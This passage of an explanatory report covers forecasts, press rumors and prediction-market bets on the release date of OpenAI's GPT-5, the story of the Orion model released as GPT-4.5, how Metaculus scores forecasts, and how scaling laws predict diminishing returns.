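# Waiting for GPT-5: forecasts, rumors and prediction markets, 2023 to August 2025

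## What was GPT-5 expected to be, and what did OpenAI say about its arrival?

GPT-5 is an AI system that the American company OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 as the successor to GPT-4, which had come out on 14 March 2023. In the 29 months between the releases, many people tried to predict when the new model would arrive and what it would be able to do. Reporters published dates from unnamed insiders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied some of these reports and dropped hints of his own. Forecasters and traders used the reports, denials and hints to estimate probabilities.

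People made forecasts about GPT-5 on two kinds of website. On a forecasting site such as Metaculus, people submit probabilities, and the site combines them into a "community prediction" and later scores each forecaster for accuracy. On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays a dollar and trades at 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold mainly uses play money. Both groups had little information beyond OpenAI's statements and what reporters learned from its staff and partners.

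### What a new GPT number meant

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in a very large collection of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to improve its predictions slightly. From 2018 on, OpenAI's method was to repeat this with a larger model and more text each time, and give the result a new number.

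| Model | Released | Parameters | Months after the previous whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | – |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | not disclosed | 33 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | not disclosed | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | not disclosed | 29 |

Outside experts have estimated that GPT-4 has up to 1.8 trillion parameters, according to *The $19.6 billion pivot*, a Fortune article on the delays to GPT-5 (Kahn, 2025). As the table shows, GPT-4 took longer to follow GPT-3 than GPT-5 took to follow GPT-4, so the wait for GPT-5 looks less strange than it felt at the time.

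In 2023, "GPT-5" was both a product that customers and investors were waiting for and a test of scaling, the practice of improving models by increasing their size, training data and computing power. Another jump in ability from a much larger pretraining run would show that scaling still worked. Altman encouraged this reading. At Stanford in April 2024, he told students that OpenAI could say "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4, and that GPT-6 would be smarter still.

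No technical standard fixed what counted as GPT-5. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that executives would decide whether a model deserved the name largely on gut feeling, or "vibes", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*. The model was a large pretrained one that OpenAI called Orion internally. Two former employees told Kahn that the company first meant Orion to be GPT-5. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 instead. When Kahn asked whether the company had failed to build a GPT model good enough for the higher number, a spokesperson said only that OpenAI remained focused on improving both of its model lines.

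The second of those lines was reasoning models. A reasoning model is a pretrained model that is trained further, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good results), to work through a problem in many written steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, were slower than GPT-4 but much better at mathematics and coding, though Kahn judged them not significantly better at writing or summarizing. They were not part of the GPT numbering. In early 2023 almost nobody outside the company expected GPT-5 to include this kind of reasoning, but by August 2025 it was half of the product.

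### 2023: "training" and "working on"

Claims about GPT-5 began before GPT-4 was out. In February 2023 the bank Morgan Stanley used Nvidia's data on graphics-card sales to argue that GPT-5 was already in training, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence, made the same claim in an early version of its open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

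Altman responded on 13 April, speaking by video link at an MIT event. BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) quotes him as saying "We are not and we won't be for some time" and calling the claim "sort of silly". Morgan Stanley was almost certainly wrong, because even the Journal's account, the least favorable to Altman, dates the start of work on GPT-5 to March 2023. The claim in the letter was probably wrong too, though the evidence for that is mostly OpenAI's own statements.

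At the same event, Altman predicted that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would make its models better in other ways. This prediction got more attention than the denial. He argued that the number of parameters should not be the goal and that several smaller models working together might do as well. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, pointed to cost as a likely motive, since GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million to train. As a forecast of OpenAI's own plans, the remark was about two years early. A year after the MIT event, Altman told students at Stanford that "we are not near the top of this curve". OpenAI's next big project, Orion, was another very large pretraining effort, and Altman did not announce until February 2025 that it would be the last of its type.

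Three more statements followed in 2023:

- On 16 May Altman told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI was not training what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to do so within six months.
- In June, at an event in India, he said "We are nowhere close to it". OpenAI was looking at new ideas that it thought GPT-5 needed, but was not ready to begin concrete work on the model. For anyone trying to guess a release date this was good guidance, because the launch was still 26 months off.
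- In November he told the Financial Times that work on GPT-5 was under way. This was true of the model that OpenAI then intended to give that name. It also came about six months after the hearing, so it does not contradict what he told the senators.

On 20 December 2024 the Journal reported that OpenAI had been working on GPT-5 "from the moment GPT-4 came out". That puts the start of the work about a month before Altman's denial at MIT, so people have wondered whether he was being honest.

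Read literally, Altman's statements are consistent with the Journal's report. Before a training run, a laboratory has to settle on a design, test it on small models, gather and clean the data, and find enough chips, all of which is work on the model. In April and May, Altman denied that OpenAI was training GPT-5 but said nothing about this earlier work. His June statement is harder to reconcile with the report because he put even "concrete work" in the future, but a company looking for the ideas a model needs is in some sense working on it.

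Outsiders could still learn less from the denials than it seemed. OpenAI settles on a model's name late, so it could say "we are not training GPT-5" while training other large models, and it had at least one other project. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's engineers began a model codenamed Arrakis in late 2022 and that the company scrapped it by mid-2023 because it ran less efficiently than they had hoped. Arrakis was meant to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, so OpenAI could fairly say it was not GPT-5. But analysts counting graphics cards could not have told one such project from another.

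The six-month promise to the Senate is more open to doubt. The Journal reported at least two large training runs for Orion by December 2024, each lasting months. If the first began before mid-November 2023, the testimony can be defended only by arguing that nobody had yet decided what that run would produce.

Altman's denial at MIT is best read as true of training, but anyone who took it to mean that OpenAI had put the next model aside was mistaken. An even stricter reading would clear him completely, because the GPT-5 released in August 2025 was not Orion, and OpenAI was certainly not training it in April 2023. But that reading would also make the Journal's sentence false, which seems like a good reason not to use it.

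### 2024: two launch dates that passed

In March 2024 Business Insider reported, citing two anonymous sources, that OpenAI planned to release GPT-5 that summer. Some business customers had already seen demonstrations, and one chief executive was impressed. Most people who repeated the report dropped some of its caveats, but The Decoder's *GPT-5, reportedly coming this summer, is "materially better" than GPT-4* made clear that the model was still in training, safety testing would follow, and there was no fixed release date.

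The reported date was wrong by a year. It may still have accurately reflected the plan, because the Journal reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had also expected the new model around the middle of 2024. It is less clear what the customers saw. If a "GPT-5" was in training in March, it was either an earlier attempt than the one OpenAI announced in May or a different model.

Altman was more careful that month. He promised an "amazing" new model within the year but would not say what it would be called. He also told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI had "a lot of other important things to release first" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5*). OpenAI did release other models before GPT-5, including GPT-4o in May and o1 in September, and either could have been the "amazing" model. A rumor of a "GPT-4.5 Turbo" started from an OpenAI blog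 page that search engines had briefly indexed, but OpenAI released no model under that name.

OpenAI's first formal statement on the subject was a brief mention in a notice about a new safety committee, published on 28 May 2024. OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model" and expected it to bring "the next level of capabilities", but gave neither a name nor a date. Reporters guessed the name, and Silicon Republic's *OpenAI forms safety committee and starts building next AI model* (2024) called it "presumably GPT-5". There is no reason to doubt OpenAI's statement. The press's guess was reasonable and probably matched what OpenAI hoped, but if the model was Orion, as seems likely, it was released as GPT-4.5.

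On 24 October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI would launch Orion by December, with trusted partners getting it first and Microsoft preparing to host it as early as November. Altman replied on X, "fake news out of control", and complained that the media were willing to print "random fantasy". The Decoder's *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year* (2024) called this an unusually harsh response for him. Altman had contributed to the rumor himself by recently posting that he was excited for "the winter constellations" to rise, since Orion is a winter constellation.

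A spokesperson was more exact, telling TechCrunch that "We don't have plans to release a model code-named Orion this year", a statement Slashdot repeated in *OpenAI Says It Won't Release a Model Called Orion This Year*. Orion did not appear in 2024 under any name, though readers used to OpenAI's phrasing might have suspected that the statement left room for a release under another name, since the company was never going to sell the model under its code name.

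The Verge's date was wrong by about two months, but it correctly reported that Orion existed, that people inside OpenAI regarded it as the successor to GPT-4, and that they had not decided whether to call it GPT-5. Altman's phrase "random fantasy" was therefore true of the release month at most, and a reader who believed his post over the article would have understood less about what OpenAI was building.

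### 2025: the roadmap and the release

On 12 February 2025, Altman published a roadmap on X that redefined GPT-5. OpenAI would first release Orion as GPT-4.5, its "last non-chain-of-thought model". GPT-5 would then be a system that combined the GPT line with the reasoning line, including o3, and decided how long to think. When someone asked when the two would come out, Altman replied "weeks / months", according to an extract saved by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

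The question had named GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5, and the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) correctly matched the two halves of the answer to the models in that order, though some reports applied the whole phrase to both. GPT-4.5 arrived 15 days later, on 27 February, at first only for subscribers paying $200 a month because OpenAI was short of computing capacity, as Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 arrived almost six months after the reply. Both halves of the reply were correct, although "months" allowed for a wide range of dates.

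The rest of the roadmap was less accurate. Altman had written that OpenAI would no longer release o3 on its own, but on 4 April he reversed this in a post that began "change of plans". He now expected to release o3 and o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, "probably in a couple of weeks" and GPT-5 "in a few months", as Willison recorded. The press treated this as a postponement, which it effectively was, although Altman had never given a release date. OpenAI kept to the new timings, releasing the two reasoning models on 16 April and GPT-5 four months after the post.

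Altman said the most exciting reason for the change was that OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought. He also admitted that it was harder than expected "to smoothly integrate everything", and said that OpenAI wanted enough capacity for "unprecedented demand", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 is on hold as OpenAI changes plans*. Outsiders cannot check the first reason, but the trouble with integration was visible in the finished product.

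The claim about the "last non-chain-of-thought model" also proved false in April, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which does not reason step by step before it answers. The claim is true only if "last" refers to the big numbered flagships.

In June, Altman said on a podcast with Andrew Mayne that he expected GPT-5 that summer, which is when it came out. The remark appears in ICAI's *OpenAI’s GPT‑5 Promises Simplified, Unified AI Interface This Summer*, a second-hand summary that still lists GPT-4.5 as a future release, so its details deserve some caution.

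GPT-5 came out on 7 August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes "one unified system" with three main parts: a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picks between them. ChatGPT users no longer had to choose a model, as Altman had promised in February, but the system still used separate models, which OpenAI said it planned to merge "in the near future". Altman had also promised free users unlimited access to GPT-5, but at launch they had a usage limit, after which ChatGPT moved them to a smaller model, GPT-5 mini.

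## How accurate were the forecasts of the release date?

For most of the wait, forecasters expected GPT-5 much too early. In December 2023 the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2024, about 11 months before the actual release, and traders on Manifold gave a 62% chance of a release before 2025. The forecasts improved a lot around the end of 2024, and from April 2025 they were accurate to within about ten days.

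The longest record of forecasts is Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), which opened the day after GPT-4 came out and drew 1,229 forecasters. A later question, Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), drew 113. Metaculus (2023) also asked for the date in a question with a condition about legislation limiting language models. The condition should have made little difference to the answer, and the question closed on 1 January 2024, so its last forecast shows what forecasters expected at the end of 2023.

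Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* and *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* both list the probability of a release before each of several months. The medians marked "about" in the table are estimates based on these probabilities, assuming that the probability rises evenly within the month in which it passes 50%. The table also includes a crowd forecast on INFER, a forecasting platform, from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*, and a Polymarket price from Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* (2025).

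| Date of forecast | Site | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Metaculus | Median September 2024 | About 11 months early |
| December 2023 | Manifold | 62% before 2025 | Not released by then |
| End of 2023 | INFER (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | 2% for a release in 2023 | Correct |
| By 1 January 2024 | Metaculus, conditional question | Median 22 January 2025 | 197 days early |
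| 20 September 2024 | Manifold | 23% before January 2025, 62% before March; median about 11 February | About 177 days early |
| Winter 2024–25 | Metaculus | Median 5 July 2025 | 33 days early |
| 13 April 2025 | Manifold | 46% before August, 70% before September; median about 6 August | About 1 day early |
| 12 July 2025 | Manifold | 24% before August, 75% before September; median about 16 August | About 9 days late |
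| Launch week, August 2025 | Polymarket (Digital Money Box) | 75% by 10 August | Correct |
| Last before release | Metaculus, announcement | Median 14 August 2025 | 7 days late |
| Last before release | Metaculus, public availability | Median 12 August 2025 | 5 days late |

Some forecasts are dated by when an archive stored a copy of the page, which may be later than the forecast itself. This hardly matters for Manifold, because the months still open for betting show roughly when each copy was current. It matters more for the winter Metaculus forecast, because copies stored on 22 December 2024 and 12 March 2025 show the same median, the same quartiles and the same 996 forecasters. A busy question is unlikely to go unchanged for 80 days, so at least one of those dates is probably wrong for the forecast. The forecast was impressive if it dates from December, but less so if it dates from March,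 because by then Altman had already said that GPT-5 was "months" away.

INFER deserves little credit for its 2%, because this was the crowd's last forecast before the question closed, when hardly any of 2023 was left. The same goes for the final forecast of 99.9% on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025).

Errors in days naturally shrink as an event gets closer, so it helps to compare each forecast with the actual remaining wait. In mid-December 2023 Metaculus implied a wait of about 275 days, when about 600 remained. In September 2024 Manifold implied 144 days, when 321 remained. Both crowds expected less than half the actual wait, so the later forecast was no better by this measure despite nine months of further evidence. The winter forecast, if it dates from 22 December, implied 195 days when 228 remained, and Manifold's April forecast was almost exact. The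 improvement therefore came between September 2024 and April 2025.

### Could a simple rule have done better?

In December 2023 the gaps between the earlier models stood at about 8, 15 and 33.5 months, each roughly twice the one before. The choice of rule for extending this series makes an enormous difference:

- Doubling the last gap gives 67 months, which puts GPT-5 in October 2028. The last gap was in fact 2.2 times the one before it, and applying that factor again gives April 2029.
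- Repeating the last gap, which was 1,020 days, gives 28 December 2025.
- Averaging the three gaps gives 19 months, or October 2024.

GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4. A forecaster who ignored the news and assumed that GPT-5 would take as long as GPT-4 had would have been 143 days late, much closer than the crowd forecasts. Metaculus was about 11 months early, and the doubling rule was more than three years late.

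Repeating the last gap between releases worked for GPT-5, but this is weak evidence for the method, because with three data points someone can nearly always find a rule that would have worked. The same method gave a date 7 months too early for GPT-3 and 18 months too early for GPT-4. Using the average of the earlier gaps is just as simple, and it gives almost the same date for GPT-5 as the Metaculus crowd did.

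Forecasters had reason to expect a shorter gap. ChatGPT had brought heavy investment into the field, and Google and others were trying to overtake OpenAI, so OpenAI would not want to go nearly three years without a new flagship model. They were right that OpenAI would release models faster. It released several, including GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, but did not call any of them GPT-5.

The agreement between Metaculus and Manifold also added little evidence, because two crowds that read the same news and can see each other's forecasts will often be wrong together. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), a blog post on forecasting, reproduced a graph in which forecasts on the two sites tracked each other. The person who made the graph even suggested writing a program to trade on Manifold using Metaculus's forecasts.

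### What Metaculus's scores mean

Metaculus gave its community prediction on the main question a high peer score of 59.2 but a low baseline score of 7.0. The scores differ because each compares the forecast with something different.

Both start from the "log score", the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. For a date, the relevant quantity is the density, meaning how thickly the forecast spreads its probability around the true date. A flat forecast, which treats every date in the question's range as equally likely, has a density of about 1. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives this formula for the baseline score of a date forecast:

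$$\text{baseline score} = 100 \times \frac{\ln(\text{density on the true date}) - \ln(\text{density of a flat forecast})}{2}$$

On this question, the flat forecast has a density of 0.95 because it assigns a 5% probability to dates after the range ends on 15 May 2026. A forecast that does as well as the flat one scores zero. The peer score instead compares a forecast with those of the other participants. It is the average difference between the forecast's log score and theirs, rescaled.

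Metaculus averages both scores over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, which here was 14 May 2026. If the event happens early, the remaining days count as zeros. The GPT-5 question was open for 876 of its 1,156 days, so a lifetime average of 7.0 means an average of about 9.2 while it was open. A score of 9.2 means that, over those 29 months, forecasters on average put only about 20% more probability around the true date than a flat forecast, which favors no date. According to Metaculus, the median baseline score for date and number questions on the site is 14.

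Despite the positive average score, the community prediction in 2023 and most of 2024 was probably worse than a flat forecast, which treats all dates up to May 2026 as equally likely. The winter forecast put a quarter of the probability between 5 July and 30 September 2025, compared with about 7% in the flat forecast. That scores about 63 points a day. If the crowd kept this up from 22 December until the release, the lifetime average would have been about 12 even if all earlier forecasts had scored zero. The actual average was 7.0, so the earlier forecasts must have scored below zero on average. Counting only from 12 March gives 8, which is still above 7.0.

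The peer score is so high partly because the community prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and a median usually scores better than most of the individual forecasters. Old forecasts probably matter more here. On Metaculus a forecast stands until its owner changes it. Someone who was sure in 2023 that GPT-5 would come in 2024, and never returned to the site, still had a forecast standing in August 2025 that gave almost no probability to the true date. Such forecasts score very badly under the log score. At the lowest density that Metaculus allows, 0.01, the baseline score is about −230. A few hundred abandoned forecasts would make any aggregate that was still being updated look excellent by comparison.

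Even the final community prediction on Metaculus appears to include old forecasts. Its lower quartile was 30 July, so a quarter of the probability was still on dates that had passed when OpenAI released the model.

Metaculus scored the conditional question only on forecasts from 2023, which makes it a useful check. Its baseline score was 13.1, almost twice that of the main question. Its forecasters were not much better informed, but they spread their probability more widely and put the upper quartile at 30 August 2025, so the true date fell within their interquartile range. Forecasters on the main question would have done better in 2023 just by being less certain.

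### What counted as GPT-5?

Bets on GPT-5's release date needed rules for deciding which product would count as GPT-5. Because the product did not exist yet, the people who wrote the rules had to guess how OpenAI would use the name, and their guesses differed.

Manifold's *Is there a Kalshi/Polymarket arbitrage regarding the GPT-5 release?* quotes Kalshi's and Polymarket's rules for 2024. Kalshi required OpenAI to announce that it had created a large language model named GPT-5, and ruled out a "spiritual successor" under another name. Polymarket accepted a model that either had that name or followed GPT-4 as GPT-4 had followed GPT-3. It also required an official announcement that the model was complete, and did not count interviews with Altman. Neither market would have paid out on a GPT-4.5.

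Traders on Manifold bet on whether these two contracts would settle consistently, which matters for arbitrage, a riskless profit from a difference in prices. Suppose that "yes" on Kalshi cost 40 cents and "not announced in 2024" on Polymarket cost 50 cents. A trader could buy both for 90 cents and expect one of them to pay a dollar whatever happened. But if OpenAI had released the successor to GPT-4 in December 2024 under the name Orion, Kalshi would have settled as "no" and Polymarket as "announced", and the trader would have lost both bets. If OpenAI had instead announced that GPT-5 existed but was not finished, both bets would have paid out. One trader noticed this second gap and wrote that "created" and "announced" might not mean the same thing. In the end OpenAI announced nothing that counted under either set of rules, so the contracts settled consistently.

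Manifold's users wrote their own rules for what counted as GPT-5. In the market on a broad release, a model with a different name counted only if OpenAI itself made clear that it was the expected GPT-5. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, a trader there asked "Does o1-preview count?" In Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?*, another asked what would happen if the next model was called "GPT-Orion". If OpenAI dropped its numbering, *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?* (2024) would have counted a new model that matched Altman's descriptions, including a jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Traders would have argued over whether a model met that test.

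The market on a release before January 2026 had the strictest access requirements. Consumers in at least four of nine named countries had to be able to use the model, and a smaller version released first did not count. The second rule was a sensible precaution, since OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 for nine months in 2019.

The naming problem also affects how harshly to judge the forecasts. In September 2024 Manifold gave a 62% chance that GPT-5 would be released before March 2025, with a median date of about 11 February. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February, about 16 days after the median date, and released GPT-5 almost six months after that date. The six-month error is the right one for scoring, because the rules were public and the traders knew that the name might change. The 16-day error is a better guide to how much they understood about OpenAI's plans.

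The choice of rules made no difference, because OpenAI used the expected name and both announced the model and released it to the public on 7 August 2025.

### Did the late forecasts rely on inside information?

Polymarket users traded far more on contracts with deadlines in July and August 2025 than on a release in 2024. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records, lists $733,000 of trading on a release in 2024 and about $2 million on a release by 31 July 2025. For the August deadlines, it lists $872,000 for 5 August, about $3 million for 10 August and about $1 million for 31 August. About half of the trading on these five contracts was on the two that expired in the week of the launch, those for 5 and 10 August.

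Prices from before that week are hard to recover. Struct's trades for the 2024 and July contracts come from the very end, when "no" cost 99.9 cents, and Orrery's *GPT-5 announced in Q4 2024?* has no price history for that contract. Accrue's *GPT-5 not announced in 2024?* lists one trader with a price of 26 cents for "not announced in 2024" and another with just under 50 cents, both undated. If 26 cents was a purchase price, Polymarket's traders at some point put the chance of an announcement in 2024 at about 74%, which would make them even more mistaken than Manifold's.

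By launch week, some people suspected that new accounts making large bets on GPT-5 belonged to insiders, according to Digital Money Box. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* summarizes that report and an analysis by Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets (trading accounts) on OpenAI-related events, including the release date of GPT-5.

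This is weaker evidence about GPT-5 than it sounds. OpenAI has not disclosed which trades led to the dismissal, and Gizmodo does not say how many of the 77 positions concerned GPT-5. Unusual Whales also has a commercial interest in finding suspicious bets. Bloomberg Law's *Race to Unmask Insider Bets in Prediction Markets Is Heating Up* (2026) reports that the company sells financial data and has launched a tool for spotting such bets on Polymarket. A new account that makes one large, well-timed bet may belong to an insider or to someone who read that GPT-5 was coming that week and signed up to bet on it.

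The clearest examples of suspected insider trading involve products other than GPT-5. In the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its browser in 2025, 13 wallets with no previous activity bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that four accounts made more than $13,000 that December by betting correctly on when OpenAI would release a new model, which turned out to be GPT-5.2. In May 2026 US authorities charged a Google engineer with making more than $1.2 million on Polymarket from confidential search data. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes this as the first such case against an employee of a public company. These cases make it likely that someone with inside knowledge also traded on GPT-5.

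Public information is enough to explain most of the late accuracy. Forecasters had followed OpenAI's statements from the start. Astral Codex Ten noted a drop in Manifold's GPT-5 forecast after Altman's denial at MIT in April 2023. On 13 April 2025, nine days after Altman's "in a few months" post, Manifold correctly had August as the most likely month, at 24%, but June was close behind at 21%. That looks more like a reasonable reading of Altman's phrase than the result of a leak. By 12 July, after Altman's podcast remark about the summer, August had risen to 51%. Digital Money Box credited the rise in Polymarket's odds in the final week to an Altman podcast appearance, posts on X and leaks to the press.

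Metaculus offers a partial test of whether the forecasts' accuracy depended on insiders. Its forecasters had no money at stake, so an insider had little reason to reveal anything there, but its last medians were within a week of the release. However, these forecasters could see Polymarket's prices and copy any inside information in them. Inside trades may well have helped to narrow the date from "the first half of August" to a few days, but they probably did little to improve the forecasts made in April and July.

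Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has argued that insiders are useful because their bets bring information to the market. For GPT-5, this could only have worked shortly before the release. In early 2024, people with inside knowledge expected a release that summer, and an employee who bet on the company's plan would have lost money.

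## What happened to Orion, and did it show that scaling had hit a wall?

Orion was better than GPT-4, but it was expensive to run and was not enough of an improvement for OpenAI to call it GPT-5. It showed that good training data was getting scarce and that, by 2025, more reinforcement learning was a better use of money than a larger pretraining run, but it did not show that the mathematical pattern behind scaling had stopped holding.

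### What reporters learned in late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly. The gain from GPT-4 to Orion was "far smaller" than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to employees quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI’s next-gen Orion model is hitting a serious bottleneck*. Orion was better with language, but some researchers thought it was not "reliably better" at other tasks, such as coding.

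Orion reached GPT-4's level after 20% of its training, according to Dataconomy, which took this as a bad sign because early training usually brings the largest gains. Another summary of the reporting, *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, puts the figure at 25%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* reports that OpenAI also trained Orion partly on text written by GPT-4 and o1, and that one employee worried Orion would resemble those older models.

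The Wall Street Journal followed on 20 December with Seetharaman's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (2024). At least two large training runs each ran into new problems and fell short of researchers' hopes. Computing for each run cost around half a billion dollars, according to the extracts on Slashdot.

### The launch of GPT-4.5

When OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it charged developers $75 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $150 per million of output, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*. GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI launches GPT-4.5, its most capable model yet*, so GPT-4.5 was 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times as expensive for output.

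OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
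| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, but o3-mini was far better than both at mathematics and fixing bugs, for a small fraction of the price. Altman had warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks".

In the system card, a safety document published with the model, OpenAI wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". It deleted the line within hours without explanation, according to *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025). The line was awkward because Orion was probably the "next frontier model" that OpenAI had announced in May 2024. OpenAI may have written it because GPT-4.5 did worse than the company's reasoning models on most of the tests for dangerous capabilities in the original card (OpenAI, 2025).

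About six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers.

### How accurate were the reports?

Most of the details outsiders could later check were right. Altman confirmed in his February roadmap that Orion was GPT-4.5. That the model was expensive to run was evident from its price, and OpenAI's launch post mentions training on "data derived from smaller models". The claim about coding was too pessimistic for the finished model, which beat GPT-4o by 7 to 9 percentage points on the two coding tests, but it may have been true of the version employees tried in 2024.

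On launch day Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, accepted that training had been interrupted, as reported, but denied that this was a sign of trouble. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that OpenAI often stops a run, works out what is wrong and restarts it, and had done so with GPT-4 and the o-series too.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in April 2025, in a podcast where Altman interviewed people who had built the model. They had begun the project about two years earlier and planned for a year before the main run, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary whose wording may not be exact. The main run would then have started around spring 2024, which fits both OpenAI's announcement in May 2024 and Altman's statement to the Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI would not start training GPT-5 within six months.

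The run was difficult. No single cluster of computers was large enough, so OpenAI had to link several, according to a transcript in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*. Hardware failed often in the early stages. One bug in the summation function of PyTorch, a widely used software library, caused a rare crash and several other problems that seemed unrelated. When the team voted on the likely cause, the correct answer got the fewest votes. At one point the estimated time to completion was about two years.

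This supports the Journal's account of a slow and troubled project but does not settle whether two full runs fell short. The team also did "very large de-risking runs", trials before the main run, and the Journal's sources may have counted one of these as a full run. The reported cost is plausible, because the research group Epoch AI separately estimated slightly under $500 million. The 20% figure and Microsoft's reported expectation of a mid-2024 release still rest on anonymous sources.

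Sources also disagree about whether Orion was meant to be GPT-5. Two former employees told Kahn that it was. On the podcast, OpenAI's staff said that each whole GPT number stands for about 100 times as much computing power and that this project aimed for 10 times, which would have made it GPT-4.5 from the start. But the Journal had reported that executives would choose the name largely by gut feeling, and Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. The former employees are probably right about what OpenAI hoped for, and the convention may explain why 4.5 seemed a suitable name once the results were in.

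### What a scaling law predicts

A language model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct one, averaged over text that it has not seen before. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of computing power, data and model size, as the podcast CoRecursive recounts. For computing power *C*, the simplest version is:

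$$L(C) = a\,C^{-b}$$

Researchers estimate the constants *a* and *b* from smaller training runs. If they then multiply the computing power by *k*, the loss changes by this factor:

$$\frac{L(kC)}{L(C)} = k^{-b}$$

*C* does not appear on the right-hand side, so ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by the same percentage whether the original run was small or large. The illustrative table below assumes that *b* is 0.05, that the first run costs $50 million and has a loss of 2, and that cost rises in proportion to computing power.

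| Computing power | Cost | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | 2.00 | 14% |
| 10 | $500 million | 1.78 | 17% |
| 100 | $5 billion | 1.59 | 20% |
| 1,000 | $50 billion | 1.42 | 24% |

Each row represents ten times as much computing power as the row above and a loss about 11% lower. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing power. Under the scaling law, returns on spending therefore diminish rapidly, so diminishing returns do not show that the law has failed.

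The formula makes two of the leaks look less alarming. If Orion's run used 10 times GPT-4's computing power, it had used twice as much as GPT-4 when it was 20% complete. Matching GPT-4 around then is roughly what the formula predicts, especially since a model in mid-training usually does worse than one that has finished training with the same computing power. The remaining 80% of the run was a further fivefold increase, which should bring about 70% of the benefit of a tenfold one, so Dataconomy was wrong to expect little from it.

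The other leak compared the step from GPT-4 to Orion with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computing power as GPT-3, and a tenfold increase is half as large on a logarithmic scale. Employees should therefore have expected a smaller gain from Orion, though perhaps not a "far smaller" one.

In the debate that followed, people used "wall" for at least three claims: that loss had stopped falling as scaling laws predicted, that lower loss had stopped making models more useful, and that developers were running out of data or money.

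### Did loss stop following the curve?

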